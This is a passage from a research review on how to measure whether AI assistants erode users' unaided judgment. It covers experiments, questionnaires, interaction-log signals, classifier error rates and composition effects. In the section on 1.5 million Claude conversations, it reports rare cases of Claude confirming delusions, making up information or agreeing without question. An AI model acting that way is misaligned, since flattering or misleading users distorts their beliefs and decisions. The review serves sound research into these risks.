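Most tests of advice-taking force people to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that measured how willing people are to withhold an answer. All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that a language model called Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong.

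In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. When the researchers displayed the AI's answer automatically, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% in the group without AI.

People with AI also got fewer questions right, though they attempted more. When participants were not paid for accuracy, those with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Some people with AI must therefore have accepted its wrong answer when they would or could have reached the correct one themselves.

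Payment had a modest effect. When people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and saw a reminder of this at every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and those without AI 41% instead of 32%.

The participants may have behaved reasonably. A right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, so answering was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Someone who believed that the AI was usually right about films should have answered, and nobody had told the participants that it was almost always wrong. Their mistake was to trust the AI on a kind of question it handles badly. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might differ with an AI that is usually right. The study had no group that could consult a friend or an encyclopedia, and people might decline fewer questions with any source that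 offers an answer.

The experiments measure what people do while the AI is available, so they don't show whether months of use make people less willing to say "I don't know" when they are alone. To test that, researchers would take the assistant away and mix questions that the evidence settles with questions it doesn't. For example, users might read short reports, half of which lack a crucial fact, and say whether each one supports a certain conclusion. Researchers could then score declining to answer the same way they score accepting advice, so that people who decline every question don't appear to have good judgment.

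### Does confidence match accuracy?

Researchers test calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, by asking them how sure they are of each answer. The simplest measure is overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the percentage correct.

In the second experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people without AI or payment had an average confidence of about 30 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right. People with AI had an average confidence of about 76 and got 10% right. The comparison is rough because people also rated their confidence when they declined to answer. Even so, average confidence roughly matched accuracy without AI and far exceeded it when a fluent wrong answer was available.

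In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which used an assistant that was right half of the time, confidence was 65% without the assistant and 77% with it. Average accuracy also rose, from 46% to about 51%, so overconfidence increased by only about six points. Reporting confidence alone would have made the harm look about twice as large.

Average overconfidence doesn't measure how well people can tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose two people each get 60 of 100 questions right. Ana says she is 60% sure of every answer. Ben says he is 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% sure of the other 40, of which six are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their average overconfidence is zero, but only Ben can tell which of his answers are more likely to be wrong and need checking.

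The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, so lower is better. Ana scores 0.24 and Ben about 0.11. If an assistant made Ben more like Ana, he could no longer tell which questions to hand over, even though his average confidence would still match the share of questions he gets right.

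There are hints that this can happen while people use AI. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people to rate their confidence after every problem and found that they were about equally confident whether the assistant was set to give right or wrong answers. Still, answers given with higher confidence were more likely to be correct.

Tests of independent judgment should measure how confident people are without the assistant. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which participants' self-confidence followed the confidence an AI expressed. Their self-confidence stayed high after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback reduced the effect without eliminating it. This persistence could be a carryover effect, so a calibration test needs the same delay after the assistant is removed as any other removal test.

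Calibration is easy to test every month, but each test needs many answers. If a perfectly calibrated person gives 20 answers with 80% confidence, chance alone will often put the number correct anywhere from 13 to 19. Asking for confidence may also affect whether people withhold answers. Marcoccia and colleagues asked for confidence ratings in one experiment, and people without AI or payment declined only 17% of the questions, about half the rate in the other experiments. The researchers suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing. Testing confidence and withholding on separate sets of questions would be safer.

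### Standard tests of reasoning

Another approach is to give people an established reasoning test without the assistant. Shaw and Nave took their problems from one such test, the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people resist a tempting wrong answer long enough to find the right one. Longer tests of critical thinking, such as the Watson-Glaser, ask people to judge whether conclusions follow and whether arguments are strong, which is closer to what a user does when deciding whether to believe an assistant.

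A study that lasts months also needs a test with good retest reliability, which is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions when nothing about them has changed. If scores have a standard deviation of *SD* and a retest reliability of *r*, the difference between one person's two scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of *SD* × √(2(1 − *r*)).

By this formula, if a test has a standard deviation of 16 points and a retest reliability of 0.8, one person's change varies by about 10 points through chance alone, so only a change of about 20 points would be convincing. An 8-point decline, like the one in the earlier example of erosion, would be too small to detect in one person. Even with a reliability of 0.9, the threshold would be 14 points. The average change in a large group varies much less by chance.

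Short tests are especially noisy. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave seven problems to 22 people, who averaged 68%. If someone can solve 68% of such problems in the long run, their score will vary by about 18 percentage points from one set of seven to the next. People who said that AI had reduced their patience with difficult problems tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.36), but with so few people, the plausible range for that correlation runs from −0.68 to slightly above zero.

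Researchers often report a different kind of reliability, internal consistency, which is how well the items on a test agree on a single occasion. A questionnaire can have excellent internal consistency and still give different results a month later, for example because it reflects people's mood. Shaw and Nave, and Marcoccia and colleagues, each tested people in a single session, so their experiments don't measure the retest reliability of *d′* or of the rate of withholding. Before using these measures over months, researchers would have to establish their retest reliability by testing people twice over a period when their use of AI hardly changes.

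High retest reliability is not enough either. If everyone's score fell by 8 points, the correlation between the two sets of scores would still be perfect. A test may also be stable because it measures something that rarely changes, and it would then miss real erosion in the skills people have handed to the assistant. For instance, a lawyer could get worse at evaluating contracts and still solve the bat-and-ball problem.

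Repeated testing is difficult because people remember the questions. Anyone who has learned why the ball costs five cents in the bat-and-ball problem can answer it correctly every month without reflecting. Researchers therefore need several versions of equal difficulty and should give them to different people in different orders. The comparison group also needs to take the test equally often, so that practice affects both groups alike. If participants take the test at home, researchers must also make sure they don't ask an assistant for the answers.

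### What questionnaires can show

Questionnaires are the cheapest method and have produced some of the most widely cited results. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more tended to have lower critical-thinking scores. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI. The reduced effort may be a loss or a sensible response to a task the AI does well.

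Other surveys have found the opposite. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* (Yan, Fang and Zou, 2026) surveyed 421 Chinese undergraduates and found that students whose AI use was one standard deviation higher rated their critical thinking about a quarter of a standard deviation higher (β = 0.257). The students' ratings of how well they could interpret, judge and act on feedback from AI accounted for most of this association.

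The disagreement may come largely from what the questionnaires measure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI as an External Cognitive Tool*, measured both use and dependence in 936 Chinese undergraduates. The six questions about use covered how often students used AI for tasks such as summarizing and revising. The 12 statements about dependence included "Without generative AI, I feel less confident in completing complex learning tasks." Another was that the student's first reaction to a problem was usually to ask AI instead of thinking it through.

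Among these students, more use was directly associated with higher self-rated academic creativity, while more dependence was associated with lower self-rated creativity. Because heavier users were also more dependent, the two associations nearly canceled out, leaving a net association of about 0.04. Researchers who surveyed these students only about use could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from researchers who asked only about dependence.

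Part of the negative association may come from the wording of the scales. The dependence scale includes statements about weakened independent thinking, and people who agree with them are also likely to rate their thinking lower on the other scale. Because the two scales partly measure the same thing, that correlation would be little evidence of what AI does.

Shared-method bias is a more general form of this problem. When the same person answers both sets of questions by the same method, anything that affects how they answer, such as a tendency to agree with statements or a good mood that day, can create a correlation. If such influences account for a quarter of the variation in each of two scales, the scales will have a correlation of 0.25 even if the things they are supposed to measure are unrelated. Yan and colleagues found an association of about this size, so even this little bias would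 be enough to produce their result, though this does not prove that the result is spurious.

Someone who believes that AI makes people lazy may, because of that belief, report both more dependence and weaker thinking. Li and colleagues tried to reduce such biases by keeping the survey anonymous, dividing it into separate sections and telling students that there were no right or wrong answers. These steps help, but both measures still came only from the students' own reports.

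Even an unbiased correlation between AI use and weaker judgment would not show which came first. People who find thinking difficult or unpleasant may turn to AI more (reverse causation). Shaw and Nave found some evidence of this in their first experiment. Participants who said they enjoyed thinking hard consulted the assistant less often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of its wrong answers. A few minutes with the assistant probably did not cause either trait.

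Spreading a survey over time does not by itself show whether AI use weakens judgment. Wei and Wang (2026), in *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning*, asked about dependence first, critical thinking later and clinical reasoning last. Students who reported more dependence at the start had lower reasoning scores at the end (β = −0.320). But like the four-week survey described earlier, this one did not measure its outcome at the start, so the more dependent students may already have been weaker at reasoning. The reasoning score also came from a questionnaire about how students approach a diagnosis. As Wei and Wang acknowledge, it does not show whether the students' diagnoses would be correct.

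The main weakness of self-reports is that people must use their judgment to rate their judgment, and the search-engine experiments showed that a tool can inflate that rating. Participants who felt 76% sure but got 10% of the film questions right would have been poor judges of their own decline. People who have read that AI damages thinking may instead rate themselves too low, because they notice lapses they would once have ignored.

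Questionnaires remain useful for things only users know, such as how it feels to work without the assistant or why they stopped checking. They can also help explain results from other tests. If *d′* falls over six months, for example, researchers can ask users whether they noticed.

### Comparing the measures

No single test covers all four parts of judgment, but several could be combined in a monthly session of perhaps half an hour. Participants could first solve new problems alone, rating their confidence on some and having the option to decline others. They could then solve a short set of problems, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice. This set would come last so that the advice cannot influence the unaided answers.

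| Measure | Part of judgment | Monthly use | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | Deciding how far to defer on numerical estimates | Yes, with new questions | The best weight changes if either the user or the assistant changes |
| Accuracy of first answers, before advice | Reaching a sound conclusion | Yes, with new questions | People may not try hard if they know that help is coming |
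| Sensitivity to wrong advice (*d′*) | Checking and recognizing errors | Yes, for groups | Needs many planted errors, which may put users on guard |
| Inclination to accept advice (*c*) | Readiness to check | Yes, for groups | Accepting more is sensible if the assistant is usually right |
| Rate of "I don't know" | Withholding an answer | Yes, with both answerable and unanswerable questions | A low rate may reflect reasonable trust in a source |
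| Confidence compared with accuracy | Accurate confidence | Yes | Needs many answers, and the ratings may encourage guessing |
| Standard reasoning tests | Reaching a sound conclusion | Only with several equivalent versions | People remember the problems, and the skills may differ from those they hand over |
| Dependence scale | None directly; records how dependent people feel | Yes | The wording overlaps with the harm it is meant to predict |
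| Self-rated critical thinking | None directly; records people's opinion of their thinking | Yes | Overconfidence can hide a decline |

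## Which signals in interaction logs are valid?

Tests of judgment take people's time, whereas AI companies already store millions of conversations with their assistants. If something in those conversations reliably predicted weaker unaided performance, researchers could look for erosion on a scale no experiment could match. Candidates include how often people use the assistant, whether they ask for finished answers, and whether they say they can't manage without it. Few researchers have checked the criterion validity of these proxies, that is, whether they predict how well people do alone.

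### What the logs leave out

Fan calls the problem the "stock–formation gap". Stock is the capability people already have and apply with AI, and formation is the growth of new capability. Logs record the task, the style of the exchange and the output, but not what the user could do alone before or afterwards. Controlled studies measure unaided capability, but the experiments she reviewed had at most about a thousand participants, while the log datasets contain millions of conversations.

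Suppose a lawyer who could write a contract clause unaided and a trainee who could not both ask an assistant to draft it. Their messages may be identical, even though only the lawyer would notice a mistake in the draft. Fan found that none of the data sources she reviewed records what a person already knows.

The logs also overrepresent skilled work. Fan combined public data from Anthropic, which makes Claude, with the education requirements of 670 American occupations. Average AI exposure was 12–13% in occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree and below 1% in those that require little preparation. These figures describe occupations, so they don't show which users are experts and which are still learning.

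In a report on 574,740 student conversations, Anthropic classified about 47% as "direct", meaning the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. This resembles the answer-copying that was associated with lower unaided scores in several experiments, but Fan points out that nobody has confirmed the two are the same behavior.

The labels themselves may be wrong. In a pilot, Fan tried to sort 2,644 descriptions of job tasks by the kind of thinking they involve, using only the first verb of each. She then had two people classify 100 of them from the full text. The two people's agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.80, but agreement with the verb rule was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rule that only searched conversations for phrases such as "write me" could fail in the same way.

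Even with both logs and test results, a study needs enough students and must compare habits in the logs with results. The class records that Fan reanalyzed contain both for 181 students, too few to detect plausible differences between styles of use. Yunus, Gay and Lee (2025), in *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness*, collected anonymized chat logs at a vocational institute in Singapore but compared exam marks only between whole groups. In one course, students with the chatbot averaged 17.0 marks out of 45 and those without it 17.4. That comparison gives some evidence about access to the chatbot but doesn't show which habits in the logs went with good or bad marks.

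Dedicated tutoring programs record every step a student takes and also test the student, so researchers can link the logs to test results and estimate which kinds of exchange go with faster learning. For general assistants, Fan found no study that connects people's conversations to their own later unaided performance at any meaningful scale.

### Thinking aloud and asking for the answer

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, the most direct small-scale check, reports two studies with board-game puzzles. The researchers recruited adults online and excluded skilled players and people who wrote poor prompts in a trial task. Participants solved one puzzle with a chat assistant based on GPT-5.5, then similar puzzles alone. The assistant had the best next move and gave it on request, so all players could get equally good answers, but the kind of help they got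 depended on how they asked.

The first study, with 139 Connect Four players, was exploratory. The researchers compared all the message types they had identified and found that people who later played well alone had more often thought aloud to the assistant, for example by explaining why a move looked risky. The second study tested whether thinking aloud and asking for solutions would predict unaided scores in Othello, a game won by the player with more of the 64 discs at the end. Its 111 players had to send the assistant at least five messages and then played two puzzles alone.

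| Share of a player's messages | Correlation with aided score | Correlation with unaided score | Plausible range, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 (may be chance) | +0.36 | +0.20 to +0.50 |
| Asking for a solution | +0.375 | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.03 |

Players who asked for the move did better with the assistant and worse without it. A company that judged habits by how well people perform with its product would therefore encourage asking for the move, even though this habit went with worse unaided play. The correlation between aided and unaided scores was −0.31.

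These correlations are useful for comparing large groups but not for judging individuals. If both measures follow a bell curve, a player who thinks aloud more than the median player has about a 62% chance of scoring above the median unaided, compared with 50% if the two measures were unrelated. A player who asks for solutions more than the median player has about a 57% chance of scoring below the median unaided.

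Another 100 people played all three Othello puzzles without AI. They averaged 21.5 discs on the first puzzle, while the group with the assistant averaged 27.3. On the later puzzles, which both groups played without AI, the assisted group as a whole did no worse, averaging 0.25 discs more (plausible range −0.58 to +1.09).

The researchers also divided the AI users by how often they thought aloud or asked for solutions, and compared each subgroup with the people who had no AI. Even the players who asked for solutions most often did not do detectably worse than the no-AI group. People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages averaged 1.78 more discs than the no-AI group (*d* = 0.59), which was the only reliable difference. But people who like to talk through their moves might have beaten the no-AI average without any assistant, so this result doesn't establish that the AI helped them.

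A signal can predict who will do worse without AI but not show that AI made them worse. In a study that found no overall harm from AI, solution requests distinguished weaker from stronger players among the AI users. A researcher with only the logs and the later scores could easily have mistaken that difference for erosion.

People in the AI group played the unaided puzzles about as well as people who had never had AI, but they rated their own success higher (2.95 versus 2.51 on a seven-point scale).

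The researchers labeled the messages by a majority vote of three language models. On 150 messages that a person also labeled, kappa was 0.94 for solution requests but only 0.62 for thinking aloud, which is the better predictor. Random labeling errors usually weaken a correlation, so the true relation may be somewhat stronger than 0.36.

Both studies were short and correlational, and the unaided puzzles came right after the aided puzzle and resembled it. Players who pay close attention to the board may both think aloud more and play better. The researchers tried to account for skill using one move each player made before the assistant was available, their confidence in that move, and a self-rating. The association remained, but these measures barely predicted unaided scores even among people without AI, so they are a poor control for skill.

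When the researchers rewrote real messages as direct requests for a move, four different AI models gave the move more often. Users' wording therefore changes the help they get, but the experiment did not test whether it changes what they can do later. Another experiment could ask a random half of players to think aloud.

### Asking for checks and pushing back

There is only weak evidence that asking an assistant to check an idea, or disputing its answer, predicts how well a person performs without it, although both habits appear to show independent judgment.

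In the Othello study, 39 of the thinking-aloud messages proposed a move and asked whether it was good. The odds that the assistant replied with its preferred move were 6.7 times as high for these messages as for other thinking-aloud messages. These requests for verification did not predict unaided scores, though 39 messages are too few to rule out a relation. They also differ from asking an assistant for its sources, which players had no reason to do in these games.

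The researchers then relabeled the conversations with another team's scheme, which includes a category for critically evaluating the assistant's replies. The share of such messages correlated at 0.10 with unaided score. With 111 players, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.09 to 0.28. Nobody had checked these labels against human ones. One player, who repeatedly questioned how certain the assistant was and scrutinized the board less, won the aided puzzle but then scored below the median alone.

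Users can push back and still end up accepting a wrong answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, a separate project from the fraction experiments described earlier, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people an assistant with planted errors. When ranking items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, nine people paused, drafted a follow-up question and then accepted the assistant's wrong ranking. One participant reported explaining the disagreement to the assistant and being persuaded. The researchers had told the assistant to defend its errors, so it may have conceded less readily than assistants usually do.

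A program that only counted objections would score these people as independent. Recording how each disagreement ended and who was right would be more informative, but judging who was right requires knowing the correct answer. A fall in objections over time would also be ambiguous, because people have less to object to when the assistant improves.

### Copying without editing

Liu and colleagues also used a browser extension to record mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Besides ranking the survival items, participants summarized a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each. For the summary and the travel plan, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. They then used software to find 10- to 60-second sequences of actions that were associated with high or low overreliance.

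In the trip task, people who kept more errors typically copied and pasted five or six times in a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing them. People who kept fewer errors did so one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted. In the ranking task, people with high overreliance returned to the assistant for each item, while those with low overreliance read its answer and then ranked the items on their own. Some people with low overreliance also spent time reading the task before consulting the assistant.

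The link between copying and overreliance is partly built into the measure, since anyone who pastes a paragraph unedited pastes its errors too. The time limit may also have encouraged copying, and participants were told to use the assistant. An error left in the finished work doesn't prove that the person could have noticed it. The software found 154 groups of similar action sequences, but only 18 passed the researchers' checks and had clearly high or low overreliance. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model, and they did not examine whether any pattern predicts how well people later work alone.

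*RelianceScope* (Jin, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to doing so. It analyzed logs from 79 students in a web programming course, who spent 20 minutes building a to-do app with a chatbot and took a ten-question test before and after. The researchers divided the conversations into 427 exchanges and coded both how the student asked for help and what the student did with the reply. For example, a student might ask a precise question but paste the answer unchanged.

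In 44% of exchanges, students were passive at both stages. They often pasted the assignment's instructions into the chat and the resulting code into their work. Students relied on the chatbot in similar ways whether or not they had shown on the first test that they knew the material. Copying is therefore a poor sign that someone lacks a skill, because people also copy what they could have written themselves.

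Jin and colleagues report that students who more often asked specific questions but used the replies passively scored lower on the later test, while those who more often made vague requests but built on the replies scored higher. Exchanges that were passive at both stages had almost no relation to scores. However, the regression included both the total number of exchanges and the counts of the nine types that make up that total, so it can't separate the total from its parts. The published coefficients reflect this problem, since those for the nine types add up to exactly the coefficient for the total (0.023). Differences between types are still meaningful, but the significance of any single type is hard to interpret.

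The test was also too easy to reveal much. Students averaged nine out of ten on questions they had already seen once, and they took it remotely, so nobody could be sure that they worked alone. The researchers had excluded 11 other logs because the students had copied code from somewhere else, presumably another chatbot. An AI company's logs also omit whatever people do with a competitor's assistant, so a user who appears to be cutting down may only have switched to another one.

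Judging how students used a reply was difficult even for people. After four rounds of practice, the human coders agreed on 84% of requests but only 72% of uses. Language models recognized passive requests and passive uses fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.76. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged cases that are real, and 1 is perfect.)

### Classifying 1.5 million conversations

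*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

A transcript rarely shows what a user's values are or what they did after the conversation, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of a user who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude agrees without question, the user's view of the relationship may become less accurate. If Claude writes a confrontational message and the user sends it unchanged,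 they may come to regret it.

To classify the conversations, the researchers first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated three forms of disempowerment potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It used the same four levels to rate conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including dependence on the assistant. To protect privacy, the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of reading the transcripts.

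| Severe rating | What it covers | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user hands moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands many personal decisions or actions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user seems unable to function without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |

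Mild forms of the three potentials were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

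To study the trend, they classified more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift toward those topics can't fully explain the rise. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp increase, but the rise took place over several months.

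The people who send ratings may also have changed. Or better models may make fewer simple mistakes, so users complain less about those and personal conversations become a larger share of the remaining feedback. The analysis compares different samples of conversations each month, so it can't show whether any individual became more dependent.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings were below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted or judged against their own values, often because the user expressed regret. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave favorable ratings. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether users' judgment is unharmed, at least in conversations like these.

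### Why potential is not measured harm

Suppose a user asks Claude to write a difficult message to their sister and replies, "perfect, I'll send this". The user may have handed over a personal decision, or the message may say just what they meant but couldn't put into words. The classifier rates both cases the same way unless the user comes back and says more.

Sharma and colleagues looked for such later evidence of what they call "actualized" disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they found signs that users had taken actions they regretted. They consider these figures lower bounds because many people who regret a message never tell the assistant. But some detected cases may be errors, because the researchers had only a handful of real examples to check their classifiers against.

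Even confirmed disempowerment would not show that a user's judgment had eroded. Sharma and colleagues write that disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities". Someone in a hurry may send a letter that misrepresents their views, although they are as able as ever to write a better one. Conversely, a person can lose a skill without being disempowered in this sense, and their example is people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The rate of disempowerment potential could therefore rise while people's unaided judgment stayed the same, or stay flat while it declined.

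Anthropic's summary uses stronger language than the data support. It defines severe potential as AI playing such an extensive role that a user's autonomous judgment is "fundamentally compromised", but it also says that the researchers could not directly confirm harm.

### How classifier errors distort rare signals

When a problem is rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a real case. A classifier catches 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the other conversations (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, the result would be:

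| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations, or about 8%, are real cases. Raising specificity to 99.9% would increase that share to about 47%, so when a problem is rare, a small gain in specificity matters more than finding the last few cases.

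Such errors can also hide a real trend or create a false one. If real cases doubled to 2 in 1,000, the classifier in the example would flag 1,178 conversations instead of 1,089, an increase of only 8%. If real cases stayed the same but specificity fell from 99% to 98.9%, perhaps because people had begun to write in a more personal style, the increase would be slightly larger.

Counting flags for each user also makes heavy users look more troubled simply because the classifier has more chances to flag them wrongly. Someone who has 300 conversations in six months would collect about three false flags on average, while someone who has 30 would usually collect none. Dividing flags by conversations corrects the average, but the result is still very noisy for people with few conversations.

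In the Claude study, the screening model and Opus 4.5 together gave a severe rating for reality distortion to only 0.076% of conversations. False alarms can't exceed that total, so the specificity for that rating is at least 99.92%. But this doesn't show what share of the severe ratings are correct, because real cases could make up nearly all of the 0.076% or very little of it.

To validate Opus 4.5's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is good agreement on a subjective question, but a one-level difference can mean calling a moderate case severe. The researchers deliberately chose many conversations that seemed severe. That helps show whether the model recognizes severe cases, but not how often it raises false alarms in ordinary conversations. Even 50 ordinary conversations with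 no false alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 6%.

The screening model also removed some real cases before they reached the larger model. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, it removed about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

The simplest improvement would be to have people read a random sample of flagged conversations from users who had consented. With a sample of 200 conversations, researchers could estimate the share that are real cases to within about seven percentage points. Finding missed cases would take much more reading, because they are scattered among the vast number of unflagged conversations.

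### How the signals compare

Users' statements of dependence seem to be the most direct evidence a log could contain. In the Claude study, some users wrote that they couldn't think for themselves, asked whether to shower or eat first, or worried about reaching their message limit. Sharma and colleagues measured stated dependence and distress over lost access on a single scale, so they don't report a separate rate for each.

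People can make such statements for reasons that have little to do with eroded judgment. A user in a crisis may have had trouble making decisions before trying the assistant. Someone upset about losing access may miss the assistant's company, or may have a deadline that evening. And a person who has lost a skill may never mention it, because the assistant is always available.

Conversations with higher dependency ratings were also rated as having more disempowerment potential. But the same model rated both from the same transcript, so shared-method bias could explain some of the association, as it can when one person fills in two questionnaires. The association is also not evidence that dependent users do worse without the assistant.

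There is also little evidence on frequency of use. In the Connect Four study, people who said they used AI more often tended to play slightly worse unaided. Each step up an eight-point scale of use was associated with about 18% lower odds of a better score. However, use was self-reported, not logged, and frequent users may have differed from others in many ways.

The table grades each signal by how well the evidence shows that it predicts unaided performance.

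| Signal | Evidence | Checked against an unaided test? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning offered | Better unaided play in two games; correlation of +0.36 in Othello | Yes, immediately afterwards | Moderate, for short sessions |
| Direct solution requests | Worse unaided play in Othello (−0.22), but no detectable deficit compared with people without AI | Yes, immediately afterwards | Weak to moderate |
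| Frequency of use | Slightly worse unaided play among people who reported frequent use | Only as self-reported use | Weak |
| Unedited copying | More planted errors kept in the same task; unclear relation to a programming test | Only as part of a broader category, on an easy test without supervision | Weak |
| Requests for verification | No relation found, in 39 messages | Yes, but with too little data | None so far |
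| Pushback | Correlation of +0.10, which may be chance | Yes, immediately afterwards | None so far |
| Stated dependence | Goes with other warning signs in the same transcripts | No | Unknown |
| Distress when access is lost | Rated only as part of dependence | No | Unknown |

Nobody seems to have checked the last two signals against an unaided test. None of these studies compared any of the eight signals with a test given weeks later, so even the better ones might predict only how people perform in the next few minutes. Their validity may also depend on the task. Thinking aloud may be a good sign in a beginner learning Othello, but its absence may mean little in an accountant who types short requests because the work is routine.

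With users' consent, AI companies could start by giving a random sample of them a short test without the assistant and comparing the results with their logs. Detecting erosion would require repeating the tests over months. Fan would forbid using such classifications for high-stakes decisions about individuals, and the error rate supports her position. An employer who used the best-supported signal to identify workers with below-average unaided skill would be wrong about nearly four in ten of them, even if the signal worked as well at work as it did in Othello.

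## Do the same people's logs change over months?

Researchers measured the rise in risky conversations with Claude using a different sample of conversations each month, so they could not tell whether any individual had changed. That requires linking each person's conversations and studying them in order. In the largest study to do this, individuals changed very little over periods of up to six months, even though the average across all users changed considerably.

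### Twelve thousand users of Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April 1 to September 30, 2024. The records didn't show which conversation was a user's first, so the researchers left out everyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months and assumed most of the others were new users.

They drew one sample to follow the population and another to follow individuals. The first included about 1,000 conversations from each day, regardless of who wrote them. For the second, they chose about 250 people who had used Copilot on exactly one day, 250 who had used it on two days, and so on up to 50 or more, and kept all of their conversations. The second sample contained 11,905 people and 812,650 conversations. About half of these people had used Copilot on at least 26 days. Such heavy users are rare, so a simple random sample would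 have included few of them.

The researchers counted conversations per day and messages per conversation, and measured message complexity by average sentence length. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the conversations by purpose and subject and rated whether Copilot had completed the user's task. The completion ratings are the least reliable. Two people who rated the same conversations agreed on only 62% of them, and many conversations that the model rated incomplete had no real task, such as those where the user wrote only "Hi".

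Hicke and Tomlinson then divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first with the last. Message complexity rose by 6–10% and task completion by 0–2%. The corresponding changes in the population were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Heavy users already differed from light users early in their records, so they had not developed their habits gradually over the six months.

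The number of messages per conversation rose by about half in the daily samples of the population but fell for individuals who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days.

These results provide little evidence about dependence, because none of the measures recorded whether people asked for finished answers, offered their own reasoning or checked what they were told. Averages can also hide individuals who change in opposite directions, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge. A light user's active days may all fall within one week, so the researchers did not follow everyone for months. The data are from 2024, and people may hand over more work to today's much more capable assistants.

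### How an average can change when nobody does

Suppose an assistant has 100 users, who each delegate 30% of their tasks to it and never change. Then 200 newcomers arrive, who delegate 60%. If everyone has the same number of tasks, the average rises from 30% to 50%:

(100 × 30% + 200 × 60%) / 300 = 50%

A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that people were becoming dependent, when the average had changed because it covered different people. This is called a composition effect, and it can also hide a real change. If the 100 original users went from delegating 30% to delegating 40% while the 200 newcomers delegated only 25%, the average would stay at 30%.

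Changes in who was using Copilot explain much of the change in its logs. Hicke and Tomlinson took people who had used it on one to four days and grouped them by when they first appeared. Those who arrived later already behaved like the later population of users.

People who quit can also create a false trend. Suppose that 50 users delegate 20% of their tasks and 50 delegate 50%, for an average of 35%. If 40 of the first group leave, the average among the remaining users is 45%, though again nobody has changed how much they delegate.

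In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) found both effects on the discussion site Reddit. The average comment became shorter over time because newer members wrote shorter comments. Among users who joined in the same year, comments became longer after an initial drop. The average activity of longer-standing members also rose with time because less active people had left, rather than because individuals became more active.

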